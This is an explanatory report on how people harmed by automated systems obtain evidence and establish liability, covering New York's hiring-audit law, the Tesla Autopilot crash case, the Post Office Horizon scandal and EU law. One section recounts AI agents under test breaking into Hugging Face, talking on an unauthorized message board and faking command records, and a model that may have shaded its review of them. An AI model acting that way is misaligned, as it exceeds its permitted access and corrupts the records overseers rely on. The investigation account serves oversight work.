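The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few results of its own, and at least one auditor created applicants' scores with a random number generator. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. Pooling hid the gaps in the pymetrics data, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance does not address the problem.

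### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the auditors called the city's hotline to complain, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

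The department agreed to 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about or to fully investigate the 17 the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account largely agrees with DLA Piper's.

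Since then the department has gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 he set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) adds that the department has more money and staff and a new research and data analysis division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. These changes address the department's lack of capacity, but employers still decide whether the law covers them.

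### Legal risks for outside testers

Outside testers often have to break a website's terms of service, which commonly forbid false accounts, automated queries and copying. The company can respond by closing their accounts, as Facebook did in August 2021 to researchers at New York University who were studying political advertisements with the help of volunteers. It can also sue for breach of contract, and even a weak case can be too expensive for a university or charity to defend.

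Criminal law is a bigger worry. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer "without authorization", and for years researchers feared that breaking a website's terms would count as such access. Several of them went to court because they wanted to use invented profiles to test employment websites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that violating such sites' terms of service would not by itself be a crime under the Act. The next year, the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that a person with permission to use a system violates the Act by entering parts that are off limits, but not by using permitted parts for an improper purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone can make part of a system off limits.

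The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act gives researchers further protection. Under it, prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, and creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites does not by itself justify charges. But the department can withdraw the policy, and companies can still sue. The data company hiQ won an important ruling under the Act on copying public LinkedIn profiles, but a court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

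Testing lenders carries an extra legal risk, because it is a crime under American federal law to knowingly make a false statement to influence a bank's decision on a loan. Testers therefore tend to stop at the enquiry stage, before anyone signs an application, so they never see the score or the refusal. In Britain, where the loan applicant lives, the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence, and as passed it contained no defence for research in the public interest.

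Some laws support testers. In 1982, the US Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue under the Fair Housing Act after a company falsely told her that no flats were available, even though she had not intended to rent one. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to let qualified researchers use their publicly accessible data to study certain risks. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing this kind of access. Neither law would help somebody test the loan vendor, which does not rent out housing or run a large platform, and accepts queries only from lenders that have signed its contract.

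## Getting the evidence from the provider

An outsider who cannot test the loan vendor's system has to obtain the vendor's records. The applicant can ask for her own data, a regulator can demand information, and a party to a lawsuit can ask a court to order disclosure. Companies also sometimes give investigators access voluntarily.

| Route | Who can use it | What it yields | How long it takes | If the company refuses |
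|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access | The person the data concern | Her data, her score and an explanation | One month, or three for a complex request | She can complain to the regulator or sue |
| Regulator's information powers | The regulator | Whatever it needs for its work | Weeks for an answer, often years for an investigation | Fines, and in some cases prosecution |
| Court disclosure | The parties to a lawsuit | Relevant documents and data, including unfavourable ones | Months or years | Anything from paying the other side's costs to losing the case |
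| Voluntary access | Whoever the company invites | What the company agrees to show | Days or weeks | Nothing |

### The right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the courts call CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had calculated automatically that she was not creditworthy enough. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that had led the operator to refuse her.

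The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain how it had scored CK. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It still disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged the city's decision, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. According to the expert, the company had to disclose her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. It also had to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

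In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that CK is entitled to a concise and easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. But a company cannot refuse to explain anything because its system is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

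In the loan case, the vendor could tell the applicant that one more point on her income rating would have got her the loan. She would also want to know which transactions lowered the rating. To find out, the vendor would have to run the prompt again with some of those transactions changed.

She can get her data under a different part of Article 15, and the Court confirmed that a person's data includes a credit profile a company has calculated about them. This may be the most useful part of the right, because she could find some errors without understanding the model. For example, the lender might have sent only two months of transactions, or the vendor might have used a credit file that still included her old card debt.

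The Vienna court had worried that a company could give a false explanation. The ruling requires a true one but does not give CK the means to check it herself. A regulator or court would have to check it, unless the company used the kind of cryptographic proof that does not disclose the formula.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case, and a statute cannot fix the result in advance. In *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, A&O Shearman expects disputes about when and how companies should consult the authorities,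 and more work for the authorities.

The ruling came more than five years after CK had won her case in Austria, and she then had to return to the court in Vienna. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

### Who has to answer, and possible changes

The right to an explanation applies to solely automated decisions, so the lender could argue that it doesn't cover this one because a loan officer made it, although the officer took only 20 seconds. The Court of Justice largely closed that gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An applicant could therefore request an explanation directly from the vendor, as CK did. She could not request one from the host if it only processes data on the vendor's instructions, because access requests go to the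 company that decides why and how to use the data.

The applicant in the example lives in Britain, where courts may take account of EU rulings made since Brexit but do not have to follow them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than the GDPR does, while keeping people's right to contest significant ones. It requires companies to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search for a person's data. It also lets a judge inspect disputed information before deciding whether the person may see it, much as the EU ruling does.

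In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the EU right of access, in the same package as the postponement of the AI Act's logging duties. Under the proposal, a company could refuse a request or charge for it if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This would depart from a 2023 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that a patient who wanted dental records for a possible claim against the dentist did not have to give a reason. With the new wording, a lender might argue that an applicant who is preparing a lawsuit is abusing her right.

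### Regulators' information powers

A data protection authority can demand far more than an applicant can. Article 58 of the GDPR lets it obtain all the personal data and other information it needs from the companies that control data and those that process it for them. It could ask the host which model produced the rating, and ask the vendor for the scores of every applicant since January. Refusing can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Trade secrets are a weaker objection here because the authority's staff are legally bound to professional secrecy.

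The EU's AI Act gives the authorities that supervise high-risk systems access to providers' documentation and their training and test data. The authorities can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. For credit scoring, these powers will matter mainly from December 2027, when the duties they help enforce take effect.

Britain's data protection regulator can demand information by formal notice. Once it has issued a notice, it is a crime to destroy records to keep them from the regulator. Since the 2025 Act, the regulator can also require a company to commission a report from an approved expert.

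The main weakness of this route is that the regulator decides whether to use it. Some regulators make little effort, as New York City's enforcement of its hiring law showed. Investigations can also take years, as in the Equifax case. The professional secrecy that makes companies more willing to hand over records can also keep those records from the applicant. She may learn that the regulator found a breach but not get the documents she needs to prove her own loss.

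### Disclosure in court

A party to a lawsuit can obtain documents from the other side. In American federal courts, it can request anything that is relevant and proportionate to the dispute, and the other side normally has 30 days to respond. English courts usually require each party to disclose the documents that harm its case as well as those that help it. In both systems, a party can also obtain documents from companies outside the lawsuit, which would matter if the applicant sued only the lender. Courts in much of continental Europe order less disclosure, although the EU's new Product Liability Directive widens it for claims about defective products.

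The value of a claim limits the evidence an individual can get. In England, a claim for up to £10,000 normally goes to the small claims track, where the ordinary disclosure rules do not apply and each side mainly produces the documents it relies on. An applicant who was refused a loan of £8,000 would probably be on that track and have little chance of seeing the vendor's records.

Even in a large case, the company under suspicion searches its own files and reports what it finds. The other side can question the search but usually cannot repeat it.

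### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a fatal crash showed the weakness of relying on a company's own search. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for a dropped phone. He said he was using Autopilot, which can control the car's speed and steering. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla.

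The most important evidence was a "collision snapshot", a package of data that engineers can turn into a video of what the car detected before the crash. The chronology below comes from the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) and Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post article, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

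| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2019 | The car sends the snapshot to Tesla, which confirms receipt. The car then marks its own copy for deletion. |
| About June 2019 | A police investigator takes the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician tells him the data are corrupted. |
| May 2023 | The plaintiffs begin requesting the crash data and video. |
| March and May 2024 | At two hearings, the court takes up the missing data. Tesla maintains that it has nothing more to produce. |
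| August 2024 | The plaintiffs get the car's computers from the police. |
| October 2024 | A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovers the snapshot and the confirmation that Tesla received it. |
| April 2025 | The judge orders Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and examining the data. |

Tesla explained that its system normally files each snapshot under an identifier for the car's Autopilot computer and another for the trip. Tesla searched for both, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the package. The confirmation left on the car proved that it had. Without that confirmation, the plaintiffs would have had only Tesla's word about what was on its servers.

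Accounts still differ on what happened to Tesla's copy. The court concluded in its order that Tesla had held the data all along. At trial, a Tesla software engineer testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database, and Law360 reported that the engineer had no explanation for the deletion. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed the relevant data were neither deleted nor corrupted.

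The recovered video showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 miles per hour, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn him. The data settled much of the argument about what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide who was responsible. In August 2025, it found Tesla 33% liable and awarded $243 million against the company, including $200 million in punitive damages.

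The dispute over the data may have increased that award. Thadani and Siddiqui quote an anonymous person familiar with Tesla's thinking who believed it probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Neither was a juror, so their opinions are weak evidence of what the jury thought. Tesla used the expert's remark to argue for a new trial. It pointed out that the judge had ruled the handling of the data irrelevant to punitive damages, yet had let the plaintiffs' lawyers tell the jury that it showed "consciousness of guilt".

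Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Judge Beth Bloom had refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and the appeal is still pending. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) announced a brief from business groups asking the appeal court to set the verdict aside, mainly because of its effect on product liability law and the size of the punitive damages.

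### What refusal costs

Before the trial, the plaintiffs had asked the judge to rule in their favour by default, or at least to treat the defect in Autopilot as proven. American courts usually reserve such penalties for a company that disobeyed an order wilfully or in bad faith, harmed the other side's case by doing so, and would not be deterred by anything milder. Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but saw too little evidence that it had hidden the data on purpose. The plaintiffs had also received the data three months before the trial, so they had lost time and money because of the delay, but their case had not been damaged.

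The outcome gives providers an incentive to keep data hidden. The penalty was light partly because the plaintiffs found the data themselves. If they had not, they could not have shown that Tesla had it, and there might have been no penalty.

A Florida state judge was less forgiving in a separate lawsuit against Tesla. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that the court ordered the company in September and November 2023 to produce certain technical documents. Tesla produced 123,000 pages, including these documents, on 25 July 2025, 22 months after the first order and four days before a hearing on the matter. In October, the judge found that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of the orders and imposed sanctions.

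Many cases settle before trial. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that in September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over another fatal Autopilot crash shortly before a jury trial. By contrast, Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister said they had turned down a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what had happened. People who accept such an offer may get their money sooner, but the next injured person has to fight for the same records from the beginning.

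The plaintiffs were also unusually lucky to have a second copy of the data. Fortune (2018) reported that federal crash investigators depended on Tesla to read data stored in the company's own format. The hacker in the Benavides case says Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. The loan applicant has no second copy to examine, because the host's records exist only on the host's computers.

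### Voluntary access: METR at OpenAI

Companies sometimes invite outsiders to examine their records after an incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, four weeks after METR and OpenAI agreed on its scope. By comparison, the plaintiffs in the Benavides case needed 17 months to get a single package of data.

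Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They spoke to nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. OpenAI paid no fee, but METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

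The records showed that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

METR's conclusions depended heavily on who had selected the records. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR objected that this search might have missed some, and OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a broader search. To test how complete the larger set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The investigators also learned from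 the extra transcripts that a word in many messages was part of an agent's name, and not a phase of a project as they had thought.

METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times. They found faked records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out that agents had altered or deleted other records without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log that the agents had no access to would have helped.

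Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident. METR caught the model making several errors, worried that it described the agents too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied.

The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and whether OpenAI's own investigation was adequate. A regulator would probably have begun with some of those questions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also admits that its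 wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

That admission shows how much an invited investigator depends on the provider. OpenAI could have refused access, and METR had no power to impose consequences. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that after a serious enough incident, companies should have to give investigators the kind of access that federal crash investigators have, by law if necessary. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers conduct or review the most important investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

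### Trade secrets

When a company objects that its records are secret, a judge can limit who reads them. An American protective order might allow the applicant's lawyers and expert to study the vendor's formula on a computer without an internet connection, but forbid them to show it to anyone else, including the applicant. EU trade secrets law allows courts to restrict access to documents, close hearings and publish edited judgments. At least one person from each side must have access, along with the lawyers. These EU rules were written for lawsuits about stolen secrets, and how far similar protection applies in a dispute about a loan depends on national law.

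A court can also appoint its own expert, as the court in Vienna did. The expert reads the formula and answers the judge's questions, and the company does not have to show the formula to the applicant. But the applicant's lawyer can hardly challenge the expert's conclusions without seeing what they are based on.

### Other people's data

To show that the vendor's scores disadvantage women, the applicant needs other people's results, and those people have not agreed to share them. Removing names helps, but three months of bank transactions can still identify someone. Comparing approval rates does not require the transactions, so the vendor could supply only each applicant's sex, score and result.

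A sample reduces the intrusion further. About 770 randomly chosen applicants from each group would usually be enough to estimate the gap in approval rates to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, using a standard approximation less cautious than Hoeffding's inequality. In November 2025, a federal judge in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, a small part of what it had stored. The court or the other side should choose the sample, or at least the sampling method, because the company could otherwise pick favourable cases.

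The Court of Justice has held that a national court may inspect other people's data itself and then release as much as a fair hearing requires. A judge can do this if redaction and sampling are not enough.

### Evidence abroad

If the host is in California and the applicant sues in London, an English judge can send an American court a formal request for evidence under the Hague Evidence Convention, but this often takes months. A more direct route is an American statute that lets a federal court order a company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit, although the court may refuse if the request is too burdensome.

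It may be easier for the applicant to seek the vendor's version records from the lender than from a vendor abroad. Under English disclosure rules, a party controls a document if it has a right to inspect it, even when another company holds it. If the lender's contract gives it a right to see the records, the applicant can ask the lender for them. A lender without that right can truthfully answer that it has nothing to disclose.

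### Cost and lack of expertise

Lawyers and judges rarely know where a software company stores its data or what to ask for. In the Benavides case, a hacker who knew how Autopilot computers worked achieved more than years of legal argument had. Tesla had suggested turning on the car's computer to see what it held. The hacker objected strongly because starting it could install updates and overwrite the snapshot, and he worked from a copy instead. Without his advice, a lawyer might have agreed to Tesla's suggestion and destroyed the evidence.

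Expert help is expensive. Tesla eventually had to pay for the plaintiffs' experts, but the plaintiffs could not count on that when they hired them. An applicant with a small claim has better prospects if many people sue together and share the expense, or if a regulator takes up the case. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a lender to pay for a report by an independent specialist, so the applicant does not have to supply the money or the expertise.

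### Records that no longer exist

A company usually has to stop its routine deletions once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a court can order it to keep particular records. In May 2025, the judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

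If the records are gone, American federal courts first ask whether the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep them and whether the same information is available elsewhere. If the information cannot be recovered and its loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the records before telling the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to the company. English judges can also draw conclusions from missing evidence, and they have more freedom to decide when that is fair.

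Such an inference is a poor substitute for the record. It might help the applicant win, but nobody would learn whether the model, the prompt or the credit file was at fault. It also works badly against routine deletion, because a host that erases every prompt within a month, under a policy it adopted long before she applied, can plausibly say that it did not intend to destroy her evidence.

The applicant's best protection is to act early. If the lender keeps its logs for only six months, it may delete the 9 March logs in September. As soon as she receives the refusal letter, she could request her data and ask the lender and the vendor in writing to preserve the prompt, the reply, the model version and the credit file. If either company deleted these records after that, it would find it much harder to claim that the loss was accidental.

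## From evidence to liability

Once the applicant has the records, a court has to decide whether they are reliable. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone shows otherwise. The Post Office Horizon case is the best-known example of what can go wrong when the accuser also controls the computer.

### The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran for the Post Office. Subpostmasters, who are self-employed and run local branches, had to cover the shortfalls it reported, and the Post Office prosecuted many of those whose accounts did not balance. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining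 convictions in 2024.

Horizon logged every branch's transactions, and Fujitsu kept the full log in a central archive. Subpostmasters could see only limited reports on their own branches. In 2019 the High Court found that software faults had created false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, staff could insert a transaction that appeared to come from the branch's own counter. The Post Office had denied for years that remote changes were possible.

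The log could also mislead people who read it in good faith. At a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, Horizon automatically reversed a payment after a connection failed, but the standard extract from the log did not make clear that the system, rather than the subpostmaster, had reversed it.

### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had wanted the change because prosecutions might fail on technical requirements. After the repeal, courts went back to the common-law presumption.

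The presumption is weak in principle. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution has to prove that it was. But the evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's support records, which subpostmasters had never seen and did not know to ask for.

Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, challenged Horizon at her trial in October 2010. Her expert had only part of the data and could suggest possible faults but not prove that one had caused her shortfall of about £74,000. Days before the trial, the Post Office's criminal lawyers had received a note about a fault that had caused discrepancies at dozens of branches, but they did not disclose it. Misra, who was pregnant, went to prison, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

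People disagree about how much the presumption contributed. *Post Office Scandal's Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. In a press release, the UK government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. But a presumption can affect a trial without being mentioned, because lawyers don't argue about what everyone assumes. Even so, the old section 69 might not have saved many defendants. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills were working, and Fujitsu's employees would presumably have been willing to say the same of Horizon.

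### Where reform stands

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts and AI outputs, and leaving out material that a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. A credit score would count as software-generated evidence. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed that prosecutors should have to prove a system's reliability, with closer scrutiny for more complex systems.

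Ministers have objected that almost every prosecution uses computer evidence, so a change could cause long delays. Baroness Kidron replied, in *Hansard's All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, that evidence this common should not be "above the law". In *Hansard's Victims and Courts Bill Debate (2026)*, Lord Arbuthnot listed France, Germany and India as countries with stricter rules, and remarked that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt.

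That debate, in March 2026, was about an amendment to abolish the presumption. It would have let courts admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The amendment's sponsor withdrew it after talks with the minister, who seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules. Another peer asked how someone harmed by a glitch could argue their case "without having proper access to the system", according to Westminster Brief's transcript.

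The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, discussed computer evidence in May, according to its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026). The item was about encouraging lawyers to comply with existing conditions, which is much narrower than abolishing the presumption. The committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record its view that rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same is true of computer evidence, new rules could make prosecutors disclose more but could not remove the presumption.

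### What a tamper-evident log would have changed

Fujitsu's archive already had some protection against tampering. The company's witness statements described how staff verified a checksum, a fingerprint similar to a hash, for each file and looked for gaps in the numbering of the records. These checks did not address errors that were in the data from the beginning, and a hash chain would have preserved those errors too. In 2015, for example, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, she pressed the key several times, and Horizon recorded the sum four times. Her accounts then showed £32,000 and a shortfall of £24,000.

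A better log could have exposed the remote changes. If each branch had signed its own transactions with a key that Fujitsu did not have, an entry inserted by Fujitsu would have lacked the branch's signature. Outside witnesses with copies of the log's daily root hashes could have detected any later rewriting. These measures would have helped subpostmasters whose accounts Fujitsu had changed, but not those harmed by a software fault.

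It might even have hurt the second group. A prosecutor could have truthfully told the jury that nobody had altered the log, and jurors might easily have concluded that the money was missing. These defendants needed Fujitsu's list of known faults, and keeping a log does not oblige a company to disclose such a list.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A prosecutor must make the court sure of guilt. In a civil case, such as a claim over a refused loan, the claimant normally has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not.

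The ordinary rule is hard on claimants when several companies are involved. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that the vendor caused a wrong score, a 35% chance that the host did, and a 25% chance that the credit bureau did. One of the three must be at fault, but the applicant loses against all of them because no single company is more likely than not to have caused the error.

Mayer Brown notes that when the equivalent rule for civil cases was repealed in 1995, no presumption replaced it. A civil defendant can still have to disprove a computer's figures. In 2007, a judge held that Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster without a lawyer, had to show that the branch accounts he had signed were wrong. He could not, and he went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay about £26,000 and the Post Office's costs of £321,000.

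The law can also shift the burden of proof towards the party with the records. Under Britain's Equality Act, once a claimant proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the other side must show that it did not discriminate. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied a similar idea in the 1989 *Danfoss* case, where women at a Danish company earned less than men on average and nobody could tell how the company set their pay. The Court held that in such a case the employer must prove that its pay system does not discriminate.

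### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains the most important new rules of this kind, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. The directive covers products that reach the market from that date, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier ones. A major software update, or a major change through an AI system's continued learning, can bring an earlier product under the new rules.

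Software is now expressly a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). According to its preamble, this includes AI systems that customers use over the internet, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it commercially.

Suppose a hospital in Dublin uses a vendor's software, built on a host's language model, to recommend insulin doses, and a patient falls into a coma after an excessive dose. The patient must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The vendor may have to compile its data into new documents, and the court can require it to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

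The patient still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but courts must presume some of these in certain situations.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The vendor failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The software was defective |
| The software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The software was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | The software was defective |
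| The software was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. In the last situation, the patient has to argue that proof is excessively difficult but doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. According to the preamble, a product that lacks a legally required logging function breaks a safety rule. This gives providers a stronger reason to build in logging than the logging duty alone.

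The vendor and the host can both be liable for the whole loss, so the patient does not have to work out their exact shares. The vendor also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arrived with a later update, if it controlled the update. The host has a defence if the fault lay in the vendor's design or in its instructions to the host. A saved copy of the prompt might therefore determine which of them ultimately pays.

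Disclosure remains the weak point because the presumption helps only if the court knows that the vendor has withheld something. The *Benavides* plaintiffs had to find a second copy of the crash data before they could show that Tesla had received it.

### Harms that the directive omits

The directive compensates people only for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for loss of data they do not use professionally. According to the preamble, discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability under it. Wrongly refusing a loan normally causes only financial loss. If the applicant lived in Dublin, she could not use the new presumptions against the vendor, however faulty its software was, unless the refusal had caused one of the listed harms, such as a recognised psychiatric illness.

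She would have to rely on other law, which the directive leaves in place. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. A draft from the Council of the EU describes it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims. If national law already gave the applicant a claim, the proposal could have helped her get evidence about a high-risk system and, in some circumstances, have the court presume a causal link between a company's fault and the system's output. It would not have created a new right to compensation.

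The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. The European Parliament returned to the subject in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

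The two sides are partly talking about different things. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies but does not compensate people who are injured, and its duties for credit scoring do not start until December 2027. Supporters of a new law have mostly talked about agents that escape from tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, describes their worry that neither people nor businesses are fully protected from large companies' experiments. A law written with that worry in mind might do little for people who are refused a loan.

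### How responsibility reaches the provider

An affected person usually deals only with the deployer, such as a lender or employer. Four cases show different ways the software's provider may also be held responsible.

| Case | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA, C-634/21 | EU data protection law | Final judgment on the interpretation of the law, December 2023 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | US discrimination law | Interim rulings of 2024 and 2025, with no finding of discrimination |
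| *Kistler v. Eightfold* | US and Californian consumer-reporting law | Allegations in a lawsuit filed in January 2026 |
| California v. OpenAI | Californian law on unfair competition and public nuisance | Allegations in a lawsuit filed in November 2026 |

The SCHUFA case began when a woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general description and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice treated a score that lenders rely on heavily as a decision in its own right, because otherwise the agency would owe her no explanation and the bank would not have the information to give her one. The Court interpreted the GDPR but did not decide whether her score was wrong or award her anything.

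In California, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggests that no person had read the application. In July 2024, a federal judge refused to dismiss much of the case. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. A spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter applicants would be different, because it only applies the employer's own criteria.

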